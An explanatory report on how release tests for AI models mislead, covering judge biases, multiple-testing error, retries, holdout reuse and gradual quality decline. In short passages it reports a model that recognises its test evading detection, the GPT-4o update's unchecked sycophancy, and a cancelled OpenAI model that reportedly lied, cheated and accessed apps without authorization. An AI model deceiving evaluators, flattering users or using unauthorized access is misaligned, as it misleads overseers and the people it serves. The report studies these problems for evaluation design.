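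Longer matches do not correct a judge's bias toward the answer shown first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 15% of comparisons, and otherwise prefers the best model's answer 60% of the time. If the developer always shows the best model's answer second, that model wins only 51% of comparisons. Its chance of winning the knockout with 101 comparisons per match falls from 94% without the bias to about 20%. Choosing the order at random for each comparison raises that chance to about 88%.

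Showing every pair in both orders cancels position bias more reliably, but it requires twice as many judgments. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistent preferences by 17% to 44% compared with random ordering. It didn't help with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose choices depended on position so often that averaging the two orders left many near-ties. Asking judges to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more inconsistent preferences, and letting them declare ties made both problems worse.

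Swapping may also not be enough when the answers are long. In pilot tests for *PsychePass* (2026), which compares models acting as therapists, the judge remained biased after swapping. The researchers instead split each conversation into stages and alternated which model's version came first, which they say made the bias negligible. They also used a four-round Swiss tournament, which gave rankings close to those from a full round-robin at about half the cost.

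Changing the order doesn't correct other biases. Ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favored the longer answer more often than people did. Many also favored answers from their own model family, which is especially concerning if a developer uses one of its own models to compare its checkpoints with a competitor's model. Combining the judges' votes didn't work better than using the best single judge.

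### Do comparisons work better than separate scores?

In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) tested whether a tournament makes an AI judge's scores more accurate. They paired answers to the same question at random and had a judge score both. The higher scorer advanced to the next round, and each answer's final score was the average of all the scores it received. The researchers used three Llama models as judges, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and compared their scores with those of human experts on 1,120 exam answers and 2,100 translations.

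When the judges saw each pair in both orders, the tournament's average correlation with the experts was 0.475, compared with 0.405 for separate scoring. The benefit depended on the task. For the largest judge, the tournament raised the correlation from 0.615 to 0.648 on individual exam answers but lowered it from 0.397 to 0.268 on translations. Sandan and colleagues suggest that a strong judge can score an answer to a simple task well without a comparison, so a second answer only adds noise.

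This experiment ranked individual answers. It did not test whether a knockout tournament finds the best model, which would have required combining results across many questions.

In *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, Xu, Li and Salas (2026) compared checkpoints, or versions, of one model that answers questions about images. Two of the three work at Meta AI. In their procedure, a judge first scores each checkpoint's answers separately, and the clearly inferior checkpoints are dropped. The judge then ranks answers from four to six checkpoints side by side. Only close contenders go on to head-to-head comparisons, and people check the cases that remain uncertain.

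To see how stable each method was, the researchers repeatedly drew 500 to 800 of about 2,400 examples and used each draw to choose a winning checkpoint. The consistency of the top choice was 0.38 with separate scores, 0.82 with side-by-side rankings and 0.89 with head-to-head comparisons. Separate scores were often nearly equal. For example, the judge gave two checkpoints 0.92 and 0.88 for describing a table that even people could not read.

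The choice of examples also affected how stable the rankings were. When the researchers removed images with unreadable text, the share of checkpoint pairs that changed order between draws fell from 32.5% to 11.2%. On the unreadable images, neither people nor the judge could tell a correct answer from a plausible made-up one.

These figures measure whether the method picks the same checkpoint again, not whether it picks the best one. A judge that always preferred longer answers would also be very consistent. The draws came from the same pool of examples and partly overlapped, so the results would probably vary more on new examples. Xu, Li and Salas say the full procedure agreed best with human judgement, but their tables report only stability. A developer could test that claim by having people compare the winner with some rejected checkpoints on new prompts.

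## What does a pass mean after many tests and retries?

Developers rarely base a release on one test taken once. A gate may check dozens of metrics, and a candidate may face several gates. Testers may look at the results while a test is still running, and a candidate that fails may return after repairs. This repetition gives luck more chances to affect the verdict. Some of these practices block more models that are fit for release, while others let through more that are unfit.

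### Many metrics in one gate

Suppose a developer compares a new model with the incumbent on 40 metrics and blocks the release if any of them shows a statistically significant decline. Each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when nothing has got worse. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

A model exactly as good as the incumbent would therefore fail this gate 87% of the time. Statisticians call the chance of at least one such error the family-wise error rate. *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* (Bratton, Parmar and colleagues, 2016) defines it, for trials that compare several treatments with one control, as the chance of recommending at least one treatment that doesn't work. In the 40-metric gate, the error instead blocks a model that is fit to deploy.

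The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A decline in any one metric then has to be significant at 0.125% to count, and the family-wise rate drops to just under 5%. But the stricter standard makes real declines harder to detect. If one metric has truly declined by three standard errors, the uncorrected test detects it 91% of the time and the corrected test 49%.

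For safety metrics, a developer may do better to keep the 5% standard and repeat only the tests that raised an alarm, each with the same number of new items. A fit model then fails about 10% of the time, and the procedure still detects the three-error decline 83% of the time. The extra testing covers only the flagged metrics, an average of two for a fit model.

### When a candidate must pass everything

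The 40-metric gate passes a model unless a test shows that it is unfit, whereas a stricter gate passes it only if every test shows that it meets a standard. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, worked out the error rates of such a stricter gate for manufactured goods. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colorfastness and resistance to fire. The buyer tests each property separately, so that a fabric below the standard has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and accepts only fabric that passes all nine. Statisticians now call this procedure an intersection–union test.

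The buyer's overall risk of accepting a bad fabric is still at most 5%, even with no correction for the number of tests. A bad fabric falls below at least one standard, and it passes the test for that standard at most 5% of the time. It can't be more likely to pass all nine tests than to pass that one. This holds even if the tests are correlated. Berger also showed that the risk is highest when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent.

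The manufacturer's risk does grow with the number of tests. If a good fabric has a 95% chance of passing each of nine independent tests, it fails at least one of them 37% of the time. Similarly, for an AI model to have a 90% chance of passing, its true performance has to be about 2.9 standard errors above the standard if there is a single test of this kind, and about 4.4 standard errors above every standard if it must pass 40 independent ones.

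Gates in a row work the same way. Five independent gates that each stop 5% of fit models together stop 23% of them. The extra gates may add little protection, because gates that don't test for a flaw may do little to screen it out. Suppose a sycophancy test catches 60% of models that flatter users too much, and four other gates each stop 5% of all models, whether they flatter or not. Those four remove flattering and sound models at the same rate, so the share of flatterers among the models that pass doesn't change. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through several gates, but none of them tested for sycophancy.

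Using several gates to look for the same flaw helps, provided they miss it in different models. The table shows how much the benefit depends on the correlation between the tests' results, assuming the results are normally distributed.

| Outcome | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit model fails at least one of 40 metrics (5% each) | 87% | 44% | 5% |
| Fit model fails at least one of five gates (5% each) | 23% | 17% | 5% |
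| Flawed model passes three gates that each catch 60% | 6% | 17% | 40% |

When checks are correlated, fewer fit models fail, but a second or third check is also less useful. Safety tests that share an AI judge have this problem.

### Looking before the test is finished

Some tests produce results gradually, such as a trial in which users vote between two models. A team may be tempted to stop such a trial as soon as the difference looks significant. If it checks five times at equal intervals, using a 5% significance test each time, it will find a difference between two equally good models 14.2% of the time. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published this calculation in 1969, and the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reproduces their figures. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives rates of 8% after two checks, 19% after ten, 32% after 50 and 53% after 1,000. With unlimited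 checks, the team would be certain to find a difference eventually.

Five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 22.6% of the time. Five repeated looks do so less often because each look includes all the votes from the earlier ones, so it often gives the same result. The error rate also depends on how the looks are spaced. Two evenly spaced looks have an error rate of 8.3%. In an example from University of Washington course notes (2023), the first look comes after 10 observations and the second after 10,000. Those first 10 are a tiny part of the second look's data, so the error rate is close to the 9.75% for two independent tests.

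These percentages include both false passes and false fails. A team that stops only when the new model looks better will make about half as many errors, all of them false passes. If it stops only when the new model looks worse, the errors will be false fails instead.

One remedy is to use a stricter threshold for each look at the data. McPherson calculated in 1974 that a team planning ten looks could keep the overall error rate at 5% by using a threshold of 1.07% each time, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He also stressed that the team should fix the number and timing of the looks in advance. More elaborate stopping rules apply the same idea.

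### Trying again after a failure

Retries are different because the model may change between tests. In a hypothetical pool, half the candidates have a hidden flaw. The gate catches 90% of these and passes 95% of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 candidates, 50 flawed and 475 sound ones pass on the first try, so 9.5% of those that pass are flawed.

If the developer can repair and resubmit each candidate that fails, up to three tries in all, the share of flawed models among the passes rises to 21%. A flawed candidate has a 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, chance of passing at least once, assuming the repairs leave the flaw in place and each test is independent. Nearly every sound candidate passes too, but most of those had already passed on the first try, so retries add fewer of them.

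Retries do much less harm if the repairs work, as the table shows.

| Procedure | Candidates that pass | Share of passes that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 53% | 9.5% |
| Three tries, repairs never remove the flaw | 64% | 21% |
| Three tries, each repair removes the flaw half the time | 90% | 9% |
| Three tries, repairs always remove the flaw | 99.9% | 5% |

If repairs work half the time, a pass is about as trustworthy as one from a single try, and far more candidates get through. If repairs always work, the only flawed models that pass are the ones the gate missed the first time.

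The number of tries can also be strong evidence of whether an individual model is flawed. When repairs never work, 65% of the candidates that pass on their second try are flawed, as are 97% of those that pass on their third, because sound models rarely need a third try. When repairs always work, none of these late passes are flawed. An outsider who reads that a model passed a safety gate would therefore want to know how many attempts it took and what the developer changed between them.

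The 21% figure assumes that each test is independent of the last. If the developer repeats the same test on a model whose answers have not changed, the model will fail again. A worse case is a repair that fixes the model's answers to the test prompts but not the underlying flaw. If such repairs reduce the gate's chance of catching the flaw from 90% to 50% on the second and third tries, 44% of the models that pass are flawed. A model that recognises the test could cause a similar drop in detection. New test items protect against repairs that fit only the old ones.

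### How feedback leaks into the next candidate

A developer can fit a model to a test without training on its questions or even seeing them. The scores alone give some information about the answers, and the developer can use information from earlier scores when developing each new candidate. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the danger with a contestant who knows nothing about the subject. The contestant submits random answers to a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions many times. About half of the submissions score above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and makes a final submission from their majority answer to each question. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages.

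After 400 random submissions, the combined answers should score about 57%. Simply choosing the best of the 400 would give about 52%. The ordinary winner's curse grows very slowly with the number of candidates, while the gain from combining them grows roughly with

√(*k*/*n*)

where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions. On 4,000 new questions, both the combined answers and the best single submission would score about 50%.

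A developer could accidentally do something similar when it tests small changes separately and then combines them, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. If it keeps the changes that raise the score on one test, some will have raised it by luck, and the combination will look better on that test than it really is. The effect should be smaller than in the demonstration because real changes are not random guesses. OpenAI has not published the data that would show how large it was for GPT-4o.

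Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced the same kind of illusion with a common method of building a classifier. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set (data kept back for testing). They picked attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Because the labels were random, its true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on both sets. Each attribute's correlation with the holdout labels was only about 0.015, but 500 of them together were enough to produce that score. The holdout score would normally be accurate to within about a point, but it was 13 points too high because the same holdout set had been used to help choose the attributes.

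### Limiting what a test reveals

How much retries can weaken a test depends on how much information the feedback contains. A pass-or-fail verdict contains one bit, while an exact score on 500 questions can contain up to nine. If all the feedback so far fits in *b* bits, the developer could have received at most 2*ᵇ* different messages, and so could build at most 2*ᵇ* different candidates in response. The chance of a badly misleading score on the next candidate is then at most 2*ᵇ* times the highest chance for any candidate chosen without feedback.

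A large test can withstand far more reuse than a small one. For a fixed candidate tested on 8,000 questions, a standard bound on the chance that the score is off by 4 points or more is about 1.5 in 100 billion. After 20 pass-or-fail verdicts, the bound for the next candidate is about a million times higher but still only 1.6 in 100,000. On 500 questions, the bound is already 40% for a single fixed candidate, so it guarantees nothing after a few verdicts.

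Dwork and colleagues used this principle to design a reusable holdout. Developers submit models to an algorithm, Thresholdout, instead of accessing the holdout set directly. The algorithm compares each model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that no answer depends much on any one holdout item.

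Each disagreement uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out the developer needs a new holdout set. Agreements use none of it, so the holdout set can last for a very large number of tests if the developer seldom overfits. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the researchers still found a good classifier. However, Thresholdout made the reported accuracy less precise, so it could be off by up to 4 points. The experiments also used looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires.

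Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for leaderboards, where the organizer needs to know only how good the best submission is. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Someone submitting random answers learns little, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach. For a fixed number of questions, the Ladder's worst error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions.

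"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin for improvement, using 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle. The resulting ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. The Ladder therefore did little harm to an honest contest. The test could not show how well the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the contest had shown little overfitting.

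*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test is small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) found another that matters more for AI developers, who usually look at many scores at once. When there is one overall score, a submission reveals new information only if it sets a record. But if coding, safety and cost are scored separately, a submission can be the best under one weighting of the three and not under another, so many more submissions reveal new information.

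For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for reliable reuse grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches about the logarithm of the number of submissions, the test size must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also simulated deliberate attacks on four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They counted a false winner whenever the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. False winners occurred 49% of the time on average when attackers saw only new records in the overall score. They occurred 95% of the time when attackers saw the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. The attackers made thousands of submissions,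 and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners. But a developer using its own internal tests normally sees every score on every task, which is more feedback than the attackers got in either case.

### Correcting the score after tuning

Another approach is to let the developer tune freely and correct the final report. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a method called SIREN for models with automatically tuned prompts. The developer freezes a shortlist of tuned configurations, then randomly splits questions not used in tuning into two halves. The developer uses one half to weight the configurations, giving higher weights to those with better scores, and the other half to measure their weighted average performance. SIREN repeats this ten times with different splits, averages the results and calculates a confidence interval.

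The researchers tried it on eleven open-weight models, using the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They tuned each model with random search and with DSPy, a program that optimizes prompts, and gave each tuner four computing budgets. The table shows how many percentage points three kinds of report were from the reference value. In the middle column, the developer picks the best configuration on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half, averaged over ten splits.

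| Subject and tuner | Top score on all questions | Best on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

These errors could change decisions. The top score correctly indicated whether the tuned model beat the untuned one in 109 of 176 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN. In one case, the Yi-1.5 model scored 19.6% on maths without tuning and had a reference value of 19.3% after tuning, but the top score was 21.4%, which made the tuning look like a success.

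However, the comparison favors SIREN because the reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture. The weights in these experiments were almost equal: a configuration scoring 5 points higher got only about 5% more weight. A developer who deploys the best configuration should do better than such a mixture, and the first column includes that real advantage in the error. The middle column is a fairer guide because it also uses a single winner, but one scored on separate questions. The first two columns differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four rows, which is probably closer to the part of the error due to luck.

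### How much have long-used benchmarks suffered?

Ordinary research has damaged benchmarks less than the attacks would suggest. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled images that researchers reused for years to compare image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for both by closely following the original procedures. On the new sets, accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% for ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026).

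But the classifiers stayed in almost the same order, and each point of improvement on the old sets corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If the later classifiers had gained their lead by overfitting, the lead should have shrunk on new images. An earlier study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also found that the best models' advantage grew. Scores more likely dropped because the new images were slightly harder. A gate with a relative cut would therefore have kept nearly the same models on the new images, while a gate with a fixed threshold could have failed many that had passed on the old ones.

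Kaggle competitions provide a second check, because Kaggle shows contestants their scores on one part of the test set (the public score) and bases the final ranking on another (the private score). A study of more than 100 competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found that the public ranking was a good guide to the final one, a result that *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes as a deep surprise to its authors. But in a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score and fell from first place to eighth in the final ranking, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other competitions in which the public and private scores diverged widely.

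Blum and Hardt suggested that one reason reuse often does little harm is that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related idea with machine-learning research agents running on Claude Opus. The agents developed models for eight tasks and checked them against the same validation set up to several hundred times. The models' scores on separate data kept pace with their validation scores throughout. Agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best did as well as those that saw exact scores.

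The researchers then had another program summarise each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases the fresh agent matched the original to within 5%. A summary that short can't carry much information about particular validation items, so the strategies had to work for more general reasons.

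The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data. Fresh agents working from short summaries could not reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so this method gives some false alarms. Still, a developer could use it to check whether a suspicious gain is real.

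Most of this evidence comes from tests with thousands of items and a single main score, but many tests of AI models are much smaller. By 2024, the organizers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). A small set of safety prompts that a developer reuses after every repair resembles those 100 tasks more than it resembles ImageNet.

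Language models can also learn the questions directly, because their training data includes much of the internet. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only initial training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those items no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. The Ladder and the reusable holdout can't prevent models from learning questions this way, because they control only what the scores reveal.

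## What happens when each model is judged against the one before it?

Developers often judge a new model by whether it is clearly worse than the incumbent. This is practical because they don't have to decide how safe or capable a model ought to be. But the standard changes with every release, so if each model is slightly worse than the last, the losses can add up without any model failing. The standard can also be too high, because an incumbent that was chosen partly by luck has an inflated score that better successors may fail to beat.

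### How small losses add up

Suppose a developer lets each new model score up to 1 point lower than the previous one on a safety test. After ten releases, the current model may be 10 points worse than the original, although every release passed. Statisticians who design drug trials call this problem biocreep. When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so a trial may instead aim to show that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, the next drug can be worse by up to the same margin and still pass.

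"Not clearly worse" can mean two things. A lenient gate passes a model unless the test shows a statistically significant decline. A strict gate, like the one used in drug trials, passes a model only if the test rules out a loss bigger than a set margin. The table compares the two gates for a margin of 1 point and a 5% error rate. Both models answer the same questions, and on 15% of the questions exactly one model is right.

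| Gate | Questions | Lowest passing result | Equally good model passes | Model 1 point worse passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 500 | −2.8 points | 95% | 86% |
| Lenient | 8,000 | −0.7 points | 95% | 25% |
| Strict | 500 | +1.8 points | 14% | 5% |
| Strict | 8,000 | −0.3 points | 75% | 5% |

Under the lenient gate, a developer who tests less can release worse models. Under the strict gate, testing less mostly blocks good ones.

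The margin permits a loss of at most 10 points in ten releases, but the likely loss depends on the candidates the developer submits. Suppose candidates are on average 1 point worse than the model they would replace, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Over ten releases under the lenient gate, quality would fall by about 8.4 points with 500 questions and 1.1 points with 8,000. Under the strict gate with 500 questions, quality would fall by 0.6 points, but only 8% of candidates would pass. With 8,000 questions, 26% would pass and quality would rise by 1.5 points.

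If candidates were on average as good as the incumbent, quality would rise by 0.8 points even under the lenient gate with 500 questions, because any gate stops more bad candidates than good ones. A steady decline in some quality therefore requires candidates that tend to be worse than the incumbent on that quality. This is unlikely for coding skill, which developers work hard to improve. It is easier to imagine for a quality that erodes under training for something else, such as honesty in a model trained to finish long tasks.

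Developers can guard against gradual decline by comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier model as well as with the incumbent. Ten losses of 1 point would then appear as a 10-point gap, which is large enough to detect with only 500 questions. AI developers can do this more easily than drug companies because they can keep an old model's weights and run it again.

Published scores are a poor way to measure a slow decline over many releases. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI compares the new model with earlier ones but warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The earlier models may also have changed, since the card uses their latest versions, which can differ from the ones OpenAI launched. A reader can therefore compare two or three generations within one card, but can't combine scores from different cards to follow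 a longer series.

### When the incumbent was lucky

In the earlier example of 16 checkpoints and a 500-question test, the winner's score was on average 3.2 points too high. Suppose a new model is truly 2 points better than that winner. If the developer tests it on a separate set of 500 questions, its expected score is 1.2 points below the winner's recorded score, and it will beat that score only about 27% of the time. If the developer instead gives both models the same 500 new questions, the new model will score higher about 88% of the time, assuming again that exactly one of the two is right on 15% of the questions.

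Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect lock-in. Rerunning the incumbent on the old questions may not remove it, because a model that gives the same answers will get the same lucky score. The effect is weaker if the successor shares the incumbent's luck, as two checkpoints from the same training run often will.

Lock-in works against biocreep because an inflated incumbent score effectively raises the pass mark, which blocks some slightly worse models as well as some better ones.

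### An experiment with self-improving prompts

Hu and Tang, who work at Meta and Microsoft, studied both problems in programs that improve their own instructions. In each round, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family saw its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program scored these on a small selection set, which was the same in every round, and replaced the current instruction with the best new version if that version scored higher. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance.

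The main experiments used models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The starting instructions were as short as "Classify the question." Hu and Tang also tested instructions on 600 held-out questions, whose results the program never saw, to check whether it was really improving.

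In a first set of runs, they scored every proposal this way. The first rewrite often helped, and on TREC 75% to 100% of first-round proposals were improvements. After that, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. On average, these later proposals lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the proposals changed these figures little.

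When most proposals are harmful, a higher score is weak evidence of an improvement. If the errors are independent, the measured gain at which a change becomes worth accepting is

average harm × (*e*² / *s*²)

where *e* is the standard error of the measured gain and *s* is the standard deviation of the proposals' true effects. If proposals do 2 points of harm on average, their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the test has an error of 4, a proposal needs a measured gain of more than 8 points. With anything less, the developer should expect it to make things worse.

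Greedy acceptance can therefore lower quality even though every accepted change looks like an improvement. Suppose every proposal is exactly 1 point worse than the current instruction, the program tests four per round on new questions, and each score has an independent error of 2 points. At least one proposal will look better in 77% of rounds, and quality will fall by about 7.7 points in ten rounds. With 16 times as many questions per round, it will fall by about 0.9 points.

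### How far the scores were from the truth

Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses and design of their main study before starting the runs. They used four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each version of the procedure. With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

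More selection questions led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points and the larger model's from 14.0 to 20.4. They made no clear difference on GSM8K, where no version of the procedure gained more than 3.1 points. On Banking77, the programs' own scores rose by 12.5 points with 16 questions, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the range of chance. An earlier set of runs showed a larger loss, but it did not recur.

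The problem also appeared with a newer model and better starting instructions. Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction it had already improved. They also tested GEPA, the prompt-rewriting program, starting from its own best result. The table gives the average gain in points on the selection questions and on held-out ones.

| Method and task | 16 questions: apparent gain | 16 questions: real gain | 256 questions: apparent gain | 256 questions: real gain |
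|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The Qwen figures come from only four runs each, so the real gains are uncertain. GEPA's real gains did not clearly grow with the number of test questions. In longer runs from a simple starting prompt, a smaller test took less effort, so GEPA could try more candidates. It had found 91 programs using 16 questions by the time it had found nine using 256. The extra search apparently made up for the weaker test, though it left the scores far too high.

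Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias in the apparent gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This check required a tenth as much testing as the loop itself. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

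### Did lucky instructions block better ones?

The evidence for lock-in comes from how far the measured gain of each accepted change exceeded its real gain. Hu and Tang predicted this excess with a model that assumes fresh questions. In the first round, when nothing had yet been selected, the prediction was right on average. With 16 questions, the excess was 9.1 points, and the model had predicted 9.0.

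Once the current instruction had won a round, the measured gains from new changes were too high by only 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. The same pattern appeared with 64 and 256 questions. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because any luck in the current instruction's score is subtracted from the apparent gain of every new change. With 16 questions, the starting instruction had a similar advantage if it had already survived a round, probably because survival also depends partly on luck.

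But Hu and Tang did this analysis after the runs and did not isolate the cause. The predictions were also off by several points for individual tasks. It is even less clear that lock-in made the programs any worse. In later rounds, 14% of proposals had a measured benefit between 0 and 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and almost none did better, so there was little left to block. Drawing new questions every round removes this source of lock-in, but it did not improve the final result in the one setting they tried, which had only three runs.

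They also tested three alternatives to greedy acceptance, and none did better over whole runs. The simplest was a significance test at the 5% level. With 16 questions, a new instruction can pass only if it gets at least five more right than the old one, an apparent lead of 31 points. Using this test lost most of the gain on TREC, where final scores were 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.

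A second rule chose the proposal that scored best on half the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It finished an average of 1.6 points behind greedy acceptance. The third rule set its standard using the average and spread of proposals' effects in earlier runs, and finished an average of 2.1 points behind. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study would probably have missed a benefit from the third rule if it was much smaller than 3 points.

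The third kind of rule worked better for single decisions on fresh questions, mainly because it accepted fewer changes. Hu and Tang suggest that on reused questions, the incumbent's inflated score may already make greedy acceptance cautious enough without a stricter rule. They don't recommend any of the three rules as a general remedy for reusing a test.

### Are model releases like prompt edits?

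Luck affects the choice of a model in the same way as the choice of a prompt, but the size of the effect is probably very different. In a selection set of 16 questions, each question is worth about 6 percentage points, while a developer may use thousands of questions and many tests before a release. The programs also considered up to 80 proposals in 20 rounds, most of them harmful, whereas a new model from a large developer usually results from months of deliberate work and is better than the last in most respects. Hu and Tang studied only instructions, with no coding or agent tasks, so their percentages can't be applied to model releases.

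Lock-in should matter least for big launches. A model that is 10 points better will beat an incumbent whose score is 1 or 2 points too high. Lock-in is a greater risk for frequent small updates and for choices among checkpoints, where the real differences may be smaller than the chance error in the scores. GPT-4o's updates, which OpenAI built from many small changes tested separately, probably resemble these experiments more closely than the step from one generation to the next does.

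Biocreep can occur even when updates are large. A model can be much better at coding than its predecessor but slightly worse at admitting mistakes, and a developer that wants the coding skill has a reason to accept the loss.

### Tests built from the old model's failures

It is natural for a developer to build a test from prompts that the incumbent handles badly. The test shows whether the next model fixes those problems, but it is an unfair way to compare the two models overall.

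Part of the unfairness comes from chance. Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts every time and fails each of the other 950 only 5% of the time. In one run it will fail about 98 prompts, and the developer makes these into a test. The model's recorded score on the test is zero, but it would pass about 46% if it were run on the same prompts again, because nearly half of the original failures happened by chance. An identical successor would therefore seem to have improved by about 46 points.

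Retesting the old model corrects for this, but another bias remains. Suppose the successor always fails 50 other prompts and fails each of the rest 5% of the time. It would score about 93% on the test, against the old model's 46%, even though the two would score the same on all 1,000 prompts. To compare them fairly, the developer needs to choose prompts without looking at either model's answers.

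OpenAI acknowledges this in GPT-6 Astra's system card. Its production benchmarks are based on difficult conversations with real users and built around cases where its existing models were "not yet giving ideal responses". OpenAI adopted these benchmarks because models had scored nearly perfectly on its earlier tests, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The fixed set of jailbreaks mentioned earlier has the same bias, because attackers designed those jailbreaks to break older models.

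Half of those jailbreaks came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps show whether Astra had learned to resist attacks beyond those in its training. But Astra still has an advantage over older models if that program also targeted them. OpenAI's multi-turn tests are fairer in this respect because the attacker adapts to each model it attacks.

These tests bias the comparison towards the new model, which makes lock-in less likely and biocreep harder to detect. A successor can do better on every known failure and still fail in new ways that no test covers yet.

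### From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

In the autumn of 2026, a comparison with the incumbent stopped one OpenAI model, while a later one passed with mixed results. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

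On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence against its unauthorized behavior. Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while other outlets called it a cancellation.

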